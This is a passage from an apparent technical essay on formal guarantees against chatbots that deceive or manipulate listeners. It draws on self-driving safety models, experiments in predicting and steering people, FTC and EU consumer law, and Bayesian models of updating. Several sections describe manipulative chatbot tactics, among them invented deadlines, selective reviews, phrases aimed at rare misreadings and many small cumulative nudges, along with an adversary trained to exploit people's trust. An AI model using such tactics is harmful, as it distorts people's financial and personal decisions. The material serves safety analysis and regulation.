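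*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls an assumption "ensurable" if the environment can keep it true whatever the controller does. A guarantee for chatbots should likewise rest only on assumptions that the chatbot can't make false. Suppose a guarantee covers only borrowers who know the interest rate. A chatbot could then meet it by hiding the rate, because the guarantee would no longer apply. The same problem arises if the guarantee assumes that people are rested and the chatbot can keep them talking until three in the morning.

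The same paper describes a more promising use of the method. A designer starts with an assumption that seems natural and weakens it as far as the specification allows, so that the system also copes with behaviour she didn't have in mind. For the loan, she could start with the trusting and credulous borrowers, whom she has evidence for, and then add the anxious one. This choice is still somewhat arbitrary, since she could have added the constructed listener instead, but it doesn't take protection away from any borrower she has evidence for.

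### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour on the road

Developers of self-driving cars have faced a similar problem with human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Avoiding every such situation would amount "to staying in the parking lot". Human drivers manage because they make reasonable assumptions about how badly other people will drive.

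Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), writes such assumptions down as numbers. It aims for a car that never causes an accident, which is less than a car that is never in one. Take a car that follows another along a single lane. The rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$, during which it may accelerate by up to $a_{\text{acc}}$, and it then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\text{min}}$. RSS assumes that the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\text{max}}$. The smallest safe gap is

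$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{min}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{max}}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

To see the downside of a larger class, suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the rear car responds after one second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² until then, and afterwards brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

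| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 84 m |
| 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| 12 m/s² | 122 m |
| No limit | 159 m |

With no limit on how hard the car ahead might brake, the rear car has to treat every moving car ahead as if it were stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. If the limit is set low, the proof fails whenever a real driver brakes harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a set of concrete, checkable rules from which one can prove that no collisions occur.

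IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE (2022), lists the minimum assumptions about foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider. A companion document (IEEE, 2024) explains how to choose values for these assumptions, update them as a situation develops and validate them. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to traffic data by defining scenarios, identifying which movements mattered for safety, and setting numerical bounds for reasonably predictable behaviour. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system in all scenarios.

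A similar list for listeners might include people who take statements at face value, forget that a claim came with a "probably", skip the small print or assume that the facts they see are typical. Lawyers have long used hypothetical people of this kind.

The comparison with braking is limited, because braking is a single number that physics bounds, and assuming harder braking only adds a few metres to the following distance. Adding one listener to the class of human models can rule out a reply entirely. A regulator could still set a maximum for credulity, as for braking, because credulity has a natural scale, the likelihood ratio that a listener assigns to a sentence. But there is no such scale for the response of someone who takes a loan because a chatbot mentioned a debt adviser.

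### Dropping improbable reactions

Robots that move among pedestrians often use a probabilistic model of where each person will go. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses the probabilities only to discard, at each moment, every action whose probability is below a threshold $\delta$. The method treats all the remaining actions as equally possible and computes every place the person could reach, and the robot stays out of all of them.

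They tested the method on a robot that expects a person to walk to one of two goals, but the person walks straight ahead to a third point between them. A standard Bayesian predictor relied too heavily on the two-goal model and gave the path ahead too little probability, so the robot hit the person in simulation. The threshold method kept the path ahead in its predictions, and the robot went around the person. Planning for every movement a person could physically make was also safe, but it made the robot take needlessly long detours. Experiments with a small real robot and a human participant confirmed these results.

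For a chatbot, the method depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a model predicts that after the chatbot says "most borrowers like you repay without trouble", 60% of borrowers will compare quotes, 35% will do nothing and 5% will take the loan at once. With a threshold of 1%, taking the loan counts as a possible reaction, so the engineer must forbid the reply. With a threshold of 10%, the model no longer includes that reaction, and the engineer may permit a reply that harms one borrower in twenty.

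Bansal and colleagues warn that too high a threshold makes the predictions over-optimistic. It can also make the robot overconfident. If the robot already leans towards one goal and ignores every step towards the other, its simulated future contains only evidence for what it already believed. Their guarantee holds only if the model is roughly right, meaning that any action likely for the real person also clears the threshold in the model.

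A robot can check its model of a person while it operates. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues treat how rational a person's actions look under the model as a sign of how well the model describes her. When her actions make little sense under the model, the robot should trust its predictions less.

The robot can also narrow its predictions as evidence comes in. Bansal and colleagues computed how long this takes for a robot that initially assigns 90% probability to a pedestrian moving at random, when he is actually walking straight. It takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds, depending on how informative his steps are, for the robot to assign 90% probability to his walking straight. Until 11.2 seconds have passed, it should guard against both possibilities. A chatbot could likewise start with a wide listener class and narrow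 it during the conversation, provided its early replies are safe for everyone in the wide class.

### How well current models predict people

Each of these procedures needs good information about people, even if only to check a computed assumption. Centaur gives some idea of what is available. Binz and colleagues built it by training the open language model Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing, and Centaur predicted those participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. Its average score corresponds to assigning a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models.

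Centaur also did well on some unfamiliar tasks. On a three-option game of a kind missing from its training data, the corresponding figure was 66%, compared with 38% for the specialised model and 33% for random guessing. On logical reasoning problems, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur gave people's actual responses a probability of only about 19%, though the untuned language model did worse.

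These are impressive results for psychology, but they describe typical choices. A worst-case guarantee depends on the most extreme reaction of the most susceptible person, and a model can be excellent on average yet predict that reaction badly.

It is harder to predict how a conversation will change someone's mind. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign, and in some it was also given the person's profile. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges. Four language models then read the conversations and predicted the final ratings.

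Predicted and actual shifts correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46. The average shift was 3.3 points, but individual shifts varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Someone who predicted the average shift for everybody would therefore have a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 22 points. The best of the four models had an error of 20. Knowing the participants' demographics and personality scores didn't consistently improve the predictions.

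The paper's abstract concludes that models underestimate how far people's beliefs move, but its detailed results include both underestimates and overestimates. Without the personal information, GPT-4o predicted an average shift of 2.0 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 5.5 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1. An engineer therefore can't correct the predictions by adding a fixed safety margin.

Shen and colleagues also ran existing detectors of manipulative language on the conversations. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the shift, and only weakly (0.14). A detector may correctly identify a text as manipulative without predicting its effect on the reader.

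Each participant had one short conversation about low-stakes questions, and the language models involved are now well behind the best available. Newer models may be better at both predicting and persuading people, in which case the predictor has to keep up with improving persuasion.

### When the persuader is stronger than the data

Data on how people react to today's chatbots cover only the kinds of things those chatbots write. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a related point about testing cars in simulation. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly, but a new policy has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the old policy never did this, the simulator may not model how people react to it. A more persuasive chatbot is likely to differ from its predecessors in a similar way,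 by saying things they didn't.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, measured how far a trained opponent can steer ordinary people. They first trained a small neural network to imitate people who were playing a game under ordinary conditions. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this imitation towards a chosen goal, since training the adversary directly on humans would have taken far too long. Finally, they had the adversary play against real people.

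In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Before every choice, it set which squares would give a reward. It assigned rewards to the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal preference would have given.

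In another task, players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and didn't see how the player was responding. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The adversary also played a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person chose how much of 20 units to send it, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the adversary chose how much to return. When trained to maximise its own earnings, it began with generous repayments, cut them once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a version trained to equalise earnings, and that version narrowed the gap between the two sides.

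These games show that an opponent can find weaknesses that are hardly visible under neutral conditions. Every reward a player received was genuine, much as every customer review can be genuine when a chatbot shows only the good ones. But the games involve no arguments and little money, so they don't measure how well a chatbot could talk someone into a loan.

The results also offer some support for models fitted to ordinary data. The adversary induced the target choice 76% of the time against the imitation player, so the model slightly overestimated human vulnerability, which is the safer error for a guarantee. But Dezfouli and colleagues warn that such models may predict poorly when an adversary pushes people into situations missing from the training data.

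The choice of psychological model mattered a great deal. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, achieved only 58% against the imitation of human players. An engineer who assumed that people learn this way and tested only that adversary would have badly underestimated what a better-informed adversary could do.

### Same behaviour, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a woman's behaviour is consistent with any wants. If harm depends on what she wants, then even perfect predictions of her behaviour wouldn't settle which replies harm her. Two women who behave identically can therefore each make a guarantee useless. If $H$ contains only a woman who always does what she wants, no reply can lead her into a choice she would rather not have made, so the guarantee permits every policy. If $H$ contains only a woman who always chooses what is worst for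 her, every choice she makes is a bad one, so the guarantee forbids every policy.

More realistic descriptions of a person can be reversed too. Let $R$ be a believable set of wants and $p$ a believable planner, the rule that turns wants into actions, biases included. Write $-R$ for the opposite wants, and let $-p$ be the planner that treats any wants as their opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

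because the two reversals cancel out. The reversed description takes only a few more symbols to write.

A preference for simple explanations may even favour absurd ones. A believable account of a person has to specify each bias and its size, which takes a lot of information. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation "she wants whatever she does" is simpler because it leaves out such details, which a realistic planner has to include.

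Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about a person's goals or rationality that observation can't supply. People must share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. But this agreement is incomplete. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer to well-known decision puzzles, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument.

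Tarsney's standard makes a normative assumption of this kind, since it measures what is good for a woman by what she would endorse after informed reflection. An engineer could avoid guessing at her wants by listing bad outcomes that anyone can check, such as a loan above a certain interest rate. Somebody would still have to choose the rate and decide that borrowers are better off without such loans even when they ask for them.

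## How consumer and AI law chose a notional person to protect

Almost any advertisement will mislead somebody, so the agencies that police advertising have had to decide whose misunderstandings count. American and European law both judge an advertisement by how an imaginary person would understand it. In American law, that person was at first close to the credulous listener and later became a reasonable one. European law uses an "average consumer", and the EU's ban on manipulative AI borrows much of its wording from the consumer rules based on that standard.

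### The credulous public

Between 1934 and 1939, a New York company sold about a million dollars' worth of "Rejuvenescence Cream", a make-up foundation that supposedly gave skin a youthful texture. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, ordered the company to stop using the word "rejuvenescence". The company replied that no straight-thinking person could believe that a cream would make her young again.

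Writing for the appeals court in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Clark (1944) rejected this defence. He wrote that the law protects "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". The FTC could demand advertisements so clear that, in Isaiah's words, "wayfaring men, though fools, shall not err therein". It didn't have to produce a deceived customer, because a "capacity to deceive" was enough.

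Although this sounds like a worst-case guarantee out of context, the FTC would probably have won under a less protective standard. The claim was false. Two medical experts testified that nothing known to medicine could rejuvenate skin, and the company refused to reveal its formula. One of the experts, a dermatologist, added that the *average* woman had heard so much about vitamins and hormones that she might take the cream for a modern miracle.

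The same court decided a harder case later that year, *Gelb v. Federal Trade Commission* (Swan, 1944). Clairol hair dye permanently coloured the hair it touched, but new hair grew in its natural colour, so the FTC forbade the makers to call the effect permanent. Swan thought it "scarcely possible" that any user expected the dye to colour hair that hadn't grown yet. After much prodding, one witness had testified that people would think "permanent" meant never having to dye their hair again, though she didn't believe this herself. The court still upheld the ban, because the law was meant to protect trusting people as well as suspicious ones.

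That witness was describing something close to a constructed listener, a person who hardly anyone in the courtroom believed existed. Even so, the ruling barely restricted the makers. Swan noted that they could still advertise that Clairol permanently colours the hair to which it is applied. They couldn't call one version of the dye harmless, because it gave allergic users a rash, but they could call it safe if used according to the instructions in the package. In both instances the imagined customer had misread a particular phrase, and a more exact phrase corrected the mistake, so the credulous standard left sellers with plenty to say even though it was strict. Rewording doesn't help with the listeners in the impossibility argument, who may react badly to any words at all.

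### Danish pastry and the unsinkable swimmer

The FTC itself narrowed the standard in a case about "Swim-Ezy", an inflatable rubber bladder worn under a swimsuit. The manufacturer, Heinz Kirchner, advertised that it was invisible, made anyone unsinkable, and made poor swimmers look like champions.

The FTC (1963) allowed a seller to call a swimming device "invisible". Most buyers would understand that other swimmers wouldn't notice it, even if someone might take the word literally. The agency still accepted a duty to protect gullible people, but not to the point of absurdity. A claim doesn't become deceptive merely because an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it unreasonably. For example, an American baker may use the name "Danish pastry" even though a few people perhaps believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

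Under this wording, the seller may ignore a mistake only if it is both rare and unreasonable. The decision left open how to treat an unreasonable mistake that many people make, or a reasonable one that few people make.

The FTC did ban the claim "unsinkable." Expert witnesses had explained that buoyancy varies greatly between people, and that some sink at once if they can't swim. A bladder around the hips might lift those people's hips and push their faces under water. The FTC also ordered Kirchner not to advertise the device as an aid to floating unless he stated prominently that it was not a life preserver and that non-swimmers shouldn't use it in deep water.

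Kirchner appealed and lost. Madden (1964) wrote in *Heinz W. Kirchner v. Federal Trade Commission* that even if the evidence showed only that *some* users would sink, the seller couldn't tell everybody that they wouldn't. The law therefore protected the small minority who read the advertisement correctly and sank, because its claim was false for them, but not the small minority who misread it by taking "invisible" literally.

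The FTC also considered danger. It thought most people would discount the boast about becoming an expert swimmer but might still conclude that they could safely swim in deep water. It therefore barred the claim that users would perform like champions but treated the claim that they would "look like" champions as harmless exaggeration.

### The reasonable consumer

In a policy statement sent to Congress, the FTC (1983) turned its past decisions into a general test, over the dissent of two commissioners. Under this test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the misleading point is "material", meaning likely to affect her choice or conduct.

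Under the FTC's statement, a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and a seller who misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" about something material has deceived them. The statement gives no percentage for "significant". If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller targets a particular audience, such as terminally ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that audience would understand the claim.

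The FTC also presumes that a consumer's interpretation of a claim is reasonable if the seller intended it. A seller who meant people to believe something foolish therefore can't defend itself by arguing that only foolish people would believe it.

Suppose the chatbot tells loan applicants that "most borrowers like you repay without trouble". This is true of the lender's customers in general, but the chatbot hasn't examined anyone's finances. The shares below are invented.

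| How applicants read the sentence | Share | True? | Counts under the 1944 standard? | Counts under the 1983 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about borrowers in general | 75% | Yes | No | No |
| A judgement about their own finances | 22% | No | Yes | Very likely |
| A promise to waive missed payments | 3% | No | Yes | Probably not |

The sentence fails both standards because of the second reading. If the chatbot adds that it hasn't looked at the applicant's finances, and everyone notices, only the third reading remains. The 1983 test then probably permits the sentence, unless the lender wanted applicants to take it as a promise. Under the 1944 standard, the FTC could still require further clarification.

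The FTC similarly treats an omission as deceptive when it leaves a false impression created by the seller's own words or conduct. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a seller who knows it isn't has to say so. But sellers needn't volunteer everything that would help a buyer. A chatbot that shows only a lender's three good reviews and hides the seven bad ones would probably be deceptive on this test, because a reasonable borrower may assume that the reviews are representative, whereas a chatbot that never discusses the lender creates no such impression.

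### The average consumer in Europe

The European benchmark took shape in a dispute over eggs that a German company, Gut Springenheide, sold as "six-grain", though the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. A German court asked whether it had to find out what actual buyers expected or could rely on what an idealised buyer would expect.

In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice told national courts to consider the presumed expectations of an average consumer who is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A national court that finds the question particularly difficult may commission a poll or an expert's report, but only as guidance. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 adopted this consumer as its general benchmark. Under its preamble, the test is not statistical, and national courts must use their own judgement to determine the consumer's typical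 reaction.

The European standard can protect fewer people than the American one. In the example above, a European court might decide that the average consumer reads the sentence as a fact about borrowers in general. The 22% who think it is about them would then not be enough to make it misleading, but the FTC could call them a significant minority and find the sentence misleading.

Critics objected that real people are less careful than this consumer, and in 2024 the Court had to respond in a case about insurance sold alongside personal loans. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes the facts. When people signed for a personal loan, the Italian bank Compass Banca also offered them optional insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority concluded that many customers saw the two as a single, inseparable offer. It wanted a seven-day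 gap between the two contracts. The bank proposed other remedies, and in 2019 the authority fined it €4.7 million.

Italy's Council of State then asked whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory, or should be assumed to have the limits that psychologists find in real people. The Court held that "reasonably" observant doesn't mean perfectly observant, so an average consumer can have cognitive biases. But a court can't call a practice unfair just because it might trigger a bias. It must be "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice materially distorts the behaviour of a reasonably informed and observant person. A practice that sways only someone "very credulous or naïve" remains lawful under this benchmark.

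The Court held that it isn't always unfair for a bank to offer a loan and insurance together. It left the decision in this case to the Italian courts, which could consider that people who apply for loans are usually in need, that the contracts were complex and arrived together, and that customers had little time.

Hinrichs and De Hert think the bar for relying on biases is rather high, and they expect courts in different countries to diverge. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary published days after the ruling, argues that better behavioural data wouldn't settle the matter. It holds that judges who use their own judgement are also deciding how much protection consumers ought to have.

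### The ban in the AI Act

The EU applied similar language to AI in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The article bans AI systems that meet four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. These have the objective *or* the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
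3. They thereby cause someone to take a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second and third conditions closely follow the 2005 directive's definition of distorting a consumer's economic behaviour, but they cover all behaviour, including voting.

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the ban covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, so it depended on purpose. The final text requires either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, and under its preamble, the harm need not be intended. The first condition still requires purpose, unless the technique is subliminal.

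The ban applies to a chatbot that invents a deadline to hurry people into ruinous loans, even if the lender never meant to ruin anyone, because the chatbot uses a deceptive technique that changes their decisions and causes significant harm. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that truthfully describes a loan to a borrower who misunderstands it and is ruined, because that chatbot used no such technique. The man who takes out a loan on reading "9:14" has no claim either. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a chatbot that tries to distort decisions and fails. Likely harm satisfies the fourth condition, but the third, read literally, requires a changed decision.

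In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the Commission reads "purposefully" broadly enough that it can cover a system nobody designed to manipulate. It recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques earn approval from the people who rate its answers. This makes the first condition depend more on how the system behaves and less on what its makers wanted.

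The article refers to "a person or a group of persons" and does not mention the average consumer. The guidelines reintroduce that standard by using the 2005 directive and its case law to explain what distorting behaviour means. The standard is a poor fit for a chatbot that tailors each message to one reader, since a message may not affect the average person because the system wrote it for someone else. A separate provision, Article 5(1)(b), covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Court of Justice has the final say on whom the article protects.

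The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaches it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 to amend the Act dealt mainly with the timetable for high-risk systems and proposed no change to the wording of Article 5(1)(a).

### What an engineer can take from the courts

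A judge can apply any of these standards without writing down a model of a human, because she only has to decide, with evidence from both sides, how a reasonable person would take one advertisement. An engineer who wants a guarantee needs that answer in advance for every sentence the chatbot might produce, and so has to turn "reasonably observant" into a rule that predicts what such a person would believe or do.

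Small differences in that rule can reverse the result. On Tarsney's definition, the chatbot's sentence deceives the woman who started at 40% if it lifts her estimate above 70%, which happens when her likelihood ratio exceeds 3.5. An engineer who thinks a reasonable borrower's ratio is never more than 3 will permit the sentence, but one who thinks it could be 5 will forbid it, because a ratio of 5 would raise the woman's estimate to 77%. Both could claim to have modelled the average consumer, and the case law gives no way to tell which of them is right.

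Experiments can't fully settle the question either. *Thematic Analysis*, a book chapter on the directive's benchmarks, observes that the average consumer's expected behaviour partly reflects how consumers *should* behave. A survey can show how many borrowers hear a promise in the chatbot's sentence, but someone with the authority must decide whether they ought to know better, much as the designers of the self-driving model wanted regulators to set the braking limits.

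Courts can also be vague because they can correct a practice after it has done harm, whereas a guarantee is meant to prevent the harm. In *Compass Banca*, the Court allowed an authority to impose a cooling-off period on a trader whose practice it had already found unfair, provided that no milder measure would work as well. The Court did not allow a general, preventive obligation of that kind under the directive.

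Still, the cases contain a useful idea about how to restrict the listener class. The FTC never struck the believer in Danish pastry off the list of people it protected. It disregarded her reading of one phrase, and she could still complain if somebody lied to her about a loan. An engineer could do the same by using a different class for each reply. Let $H_x$ contain the listeners whose reaction to reply $x$ is a reasonable one. The permitted replies are then

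$$P = \{x : x \in S(h) \text{ for every } h \in H_x\}.$$

If a borrower would rush to a lender on hearing "talk to a debt adviser first", her reaction no longer rules out that reply, but her reaction to an invented deadline still counts. This is fairer than excluding her. It is also harder for the engineer, who has to judge reactions sentence by sentence, and in a long conversation a reaction that looks absurd by itself may be reasonable given what the chatbot wrote earlier.

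A second refinement, based on the example of Kirchner's swimmers, is to count rarer reactions when the possible harm is worse. A 3% chance of misunderstanding may be tolerable in a description of pastry but not in advice about deep water.

The rule about intended readings would be especially valuable against a persuasive chatbot, which might learn that one borrower in a thousand reads a certain phrase as a promise, and then use the phrase on exactly those borrowers. If the engineer only counted how many borrowers read it that way, the phrase would be excused because the reading is rare. It would not be excused if the engineer counted every reading the system is trying to produce. Internal memos and sales scripts can show which reading a human seller intended, but a chatbot may leave no such record.

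## Holding the system to what a roughly rational listener would do

To turn "reasonably observant" into a rule, an engineer can start from Bayes' rule and allow for some error on either side. The result is a *rationality envelope*, a band of permitted responses around what a rational listener would conclude from the same words. A guarantee built on it covers exactly those listeners whose responses stay inside the band.

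### A band around Bayes' rule

In 1980 the economist David Grether added two exponents to Bayes' rule:

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{prior odds})^a \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^b.$$

A Bayesian has $a = b = 1$. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) explains that a listener with $b$ below 1 under-reacts to new evidence, and one with $b$ above 1 over-reacts. If $a$ is below 1, she gives too little weight to her prior beliefs, an error called base-rate neglect.

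Suppose a listener starts with even odds, weights her prior correctly ($a = 1$) and reads a sentence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule gives her a probability of 75%. If the engineer allows any $b$ from 0.5 to 2, she may end up anywhere between 63% and 90%. The likelihood ratio has to be the correct one for how the chatbot really behaves, because if each listener could supply her own, the band would contain every reaction.

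The woman in the earlier example starts out 40% confident that she can repay the loan. On Tarsney's definition, a message deceives her if it lowers her estimate or raises it above 70%. The likelihood ratios below are invented.

| Message | Likelihood ratio | Belief if b = 0.5 | Belief if b = 1 | Belief if b = 2 | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most borrowers like you repay without trouble" | 3 | 54% | 67% | 86% | No |
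| "Slightly more than half of borrowers like you repay without trouble" | 1.5 | 45% | 50% | 60% | Yes |
| "The next train leaves at 9:14" | 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| "You would probably struggle with this loan" | 1/3 | 28% | 18% | 7% | No |

The standard therefore forbids the first message because of listeners near the top of the band, even though a perfect Bayesian could read it safely. It allows the train time because an irrelevant message has a ratio of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the message can't move anyone in the band. The man who takes out a loan on reading "9:14" must then be outside the band, and the standard excludes him without anyone having to anticipate his case. The credulous borrower, who treats a ratio of 3 as 30, is also outside it, since she would need a $b$ of about 3.1.

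The engineer also has to connect beliefs to actions, for instance by assuming that the woman signs only if she is at least 70% confident. Without such a rule, the listener class would still include people who draw the right conclusion from the train time and take out the loan anyway.

### How far real people stray

In *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), the average exponents in one set of experimental data were 0.681 on the prior and 2.196 on the evidence. A band that stops at 2 would therefore exclude even the average participant in that study.

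Other experiments suggest that no single exponent describes people well. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths. The participants overreacted to weak evidence, treating very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to strong evidence. Overreaction gave way to underreaction at evidence that should move a person from 50% to about 64%. Earlier experiments had mostly used stronger evidence, which helps explain why they usually found underreaction.

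The fitted curve in that study implies that a chatbot could sway a borrower too far by sending small encouragements one at a time. If we measure strength by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average person perceives a strength of $S$ as $0.88\,S^{0.76}$. Twenty messages, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, have a combined ratio of about 6.7, which should take someone from 50% to 87%. A single message of that combined strength would take the average person to only 81%, but the twenty separate messages would take them to 95% if the curve applies to each. The real effect is probably smaller, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people pay too little attention to how many signals they have received.

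A better band would let $b$ depend on the strength of the message, with a higher ceiling for weak evidence. It might also need to vary between people, since participants who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection made larger errors in both directions.

### What long conversations do to the band

Small differences in how listeners weigh evidence compound over several messages. After three messages with a likelihood ratio of 3, a Bayesian who started at 50% is at 96%, while roughly rational listeners range from 84% to 99.9%. The listener who updates most passes 99% on the third message, the Bayesian on the fifth, and the one who updates least on the ninth. A guarantee that forbids pushing any of these listeners past 99% would have to stop the chatbot after two such messages, even if the claim they support is probably true.

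The damage depends heavily on whether each listener keeps the same exponent throughout. Suppose the chatbot gives the woman one piece of good news with a ratio of 3 and one piece of bad news with a ratio of 1/3. If her $b$ is fixed at any value, the two cancel and her belief doesn't change. But if she gives good news a weight of 2 and bad news a weight of 0.5, both of which the band allows, one balanced pair takes her from 50% to 84%, and three pairs take her to 99.3%. Another listener could do the reverse and become just as sure that the loan is a bad idea. With varying exponents, the range of beliefs the band allows widens with the total amount of evidence, even when the evidence is perfectly balanced, so a long enough conversation breaks the guarantee whatever the chatbot tells people. However, people do weigh welcome and unwelcome news differently, so a fixed exponent describes them less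 accurately.

The exponent on the prior causes a different problem. If $a$ is below 1 and the rule applies afresh at every message, even irrelevant messages move a listener's belief towards 50%. With $a$ at 0.681, someone who starts out giving a 5% chance to the claim that vaccines are dangerous would give it 28% after three irrelevant messages and 48% after ten. Hardly anyone behaves like this, and a guarantee that covered such listeners would bring back the problem with the train time. The engineer can avoid this drift by applying $a$ once per conversation or by setting it to 1.

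### The 1/99 bound

A narrow band could protect a listener at most as well as perfect reasoning would. Suppose a claim is false, and a Bayesian listener starts with even odds on it. Suppose also that her model of the speaker is correct, meaning that for every message she knows how likely the speaker was to send it if the claim were true and if it were false, though she needn't know what the speaker knows. Then the chance that she ever reaches 99% confidence in the claim is at most 1/99, however long the conversation lasts and however cunning the speaker is.

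The proof takes two steps. Write $F$ for the case in which the false claim is true and $T$ for the way things really are. Each message $m$ multiplies her odds on the claim by $P(m \mid F)/P(m \mid T)$, and the speaker in fact sends it with probability $P(m \mid T)$. The average multiplier is therefore

$$\sum_m P(m \mid T)\,\frac{P(m \mid F)}{P(m \mid T)} = \sum_m P(m \mid F) = 1,$$

or less than 1 if the speaker would send some messages only when the claim is true. So her odds have no tendency to rise. They behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, which mathematicians call a martingale. Any speaker who adapts to her replies is still playing a fair game, since the sum comes to 1 after every history.

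Suppose she stops the conversation as soon as her odds reach 99 to 1. They began at 1, so their average when she stops is at most 1. If she reached 99 with probability $p$, that outcome alone would contribute $99p$ to the average, so $p$ can't exceed 1/99. This is Ville's inequality. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville formulated the underlying idea in 1939, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies it to posterior odds in the same way. Pruss (2012) credits a similar inequality to Richard Royall's book *Statistical Evidence* and concludes that a Bayesian with correct likelihoods can't be bound to end up certain of a falsehood, though she may never reach the truth because the evidence may run out.

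In general, the chance that a listener reaches a given threshold of confidence in a falsehood is at most her starting odds on it divided by the odds at the threshold. This bound is strong when the threshold is extreme confidence but weak when it is moderate. The woman who starts at 40% and signs at 70% has starting odds of 2/3 and threshold odds of 7/3, so under the bound a speaker could still lead her into a loan she can't afford up to 29% of the time.

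Listeners elsewhere in the band keep some of this protection. *Divisible Updating* studies people whose beliefs don't follow Bayes' rule but correspond to "shadow" beliefs that do. A listener with $a = 1$ and a fixed $b$ is such a person, because raising her odds to the power $1/b$ gives shadow odds that follow Bayes' rule. She reaches 99% only when the shadow odds reach $99^{1/b}$. For $b = 2$ that is about 10, so the chance of her ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 10%. For $b = 0.5$ the chance is at most about one in 9,800. The argument fails if $b$ can change from message to message.

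### The prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a speaker can achieve against an ideally rational listener. In one example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions. He can design the investigation however he likes, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed it.

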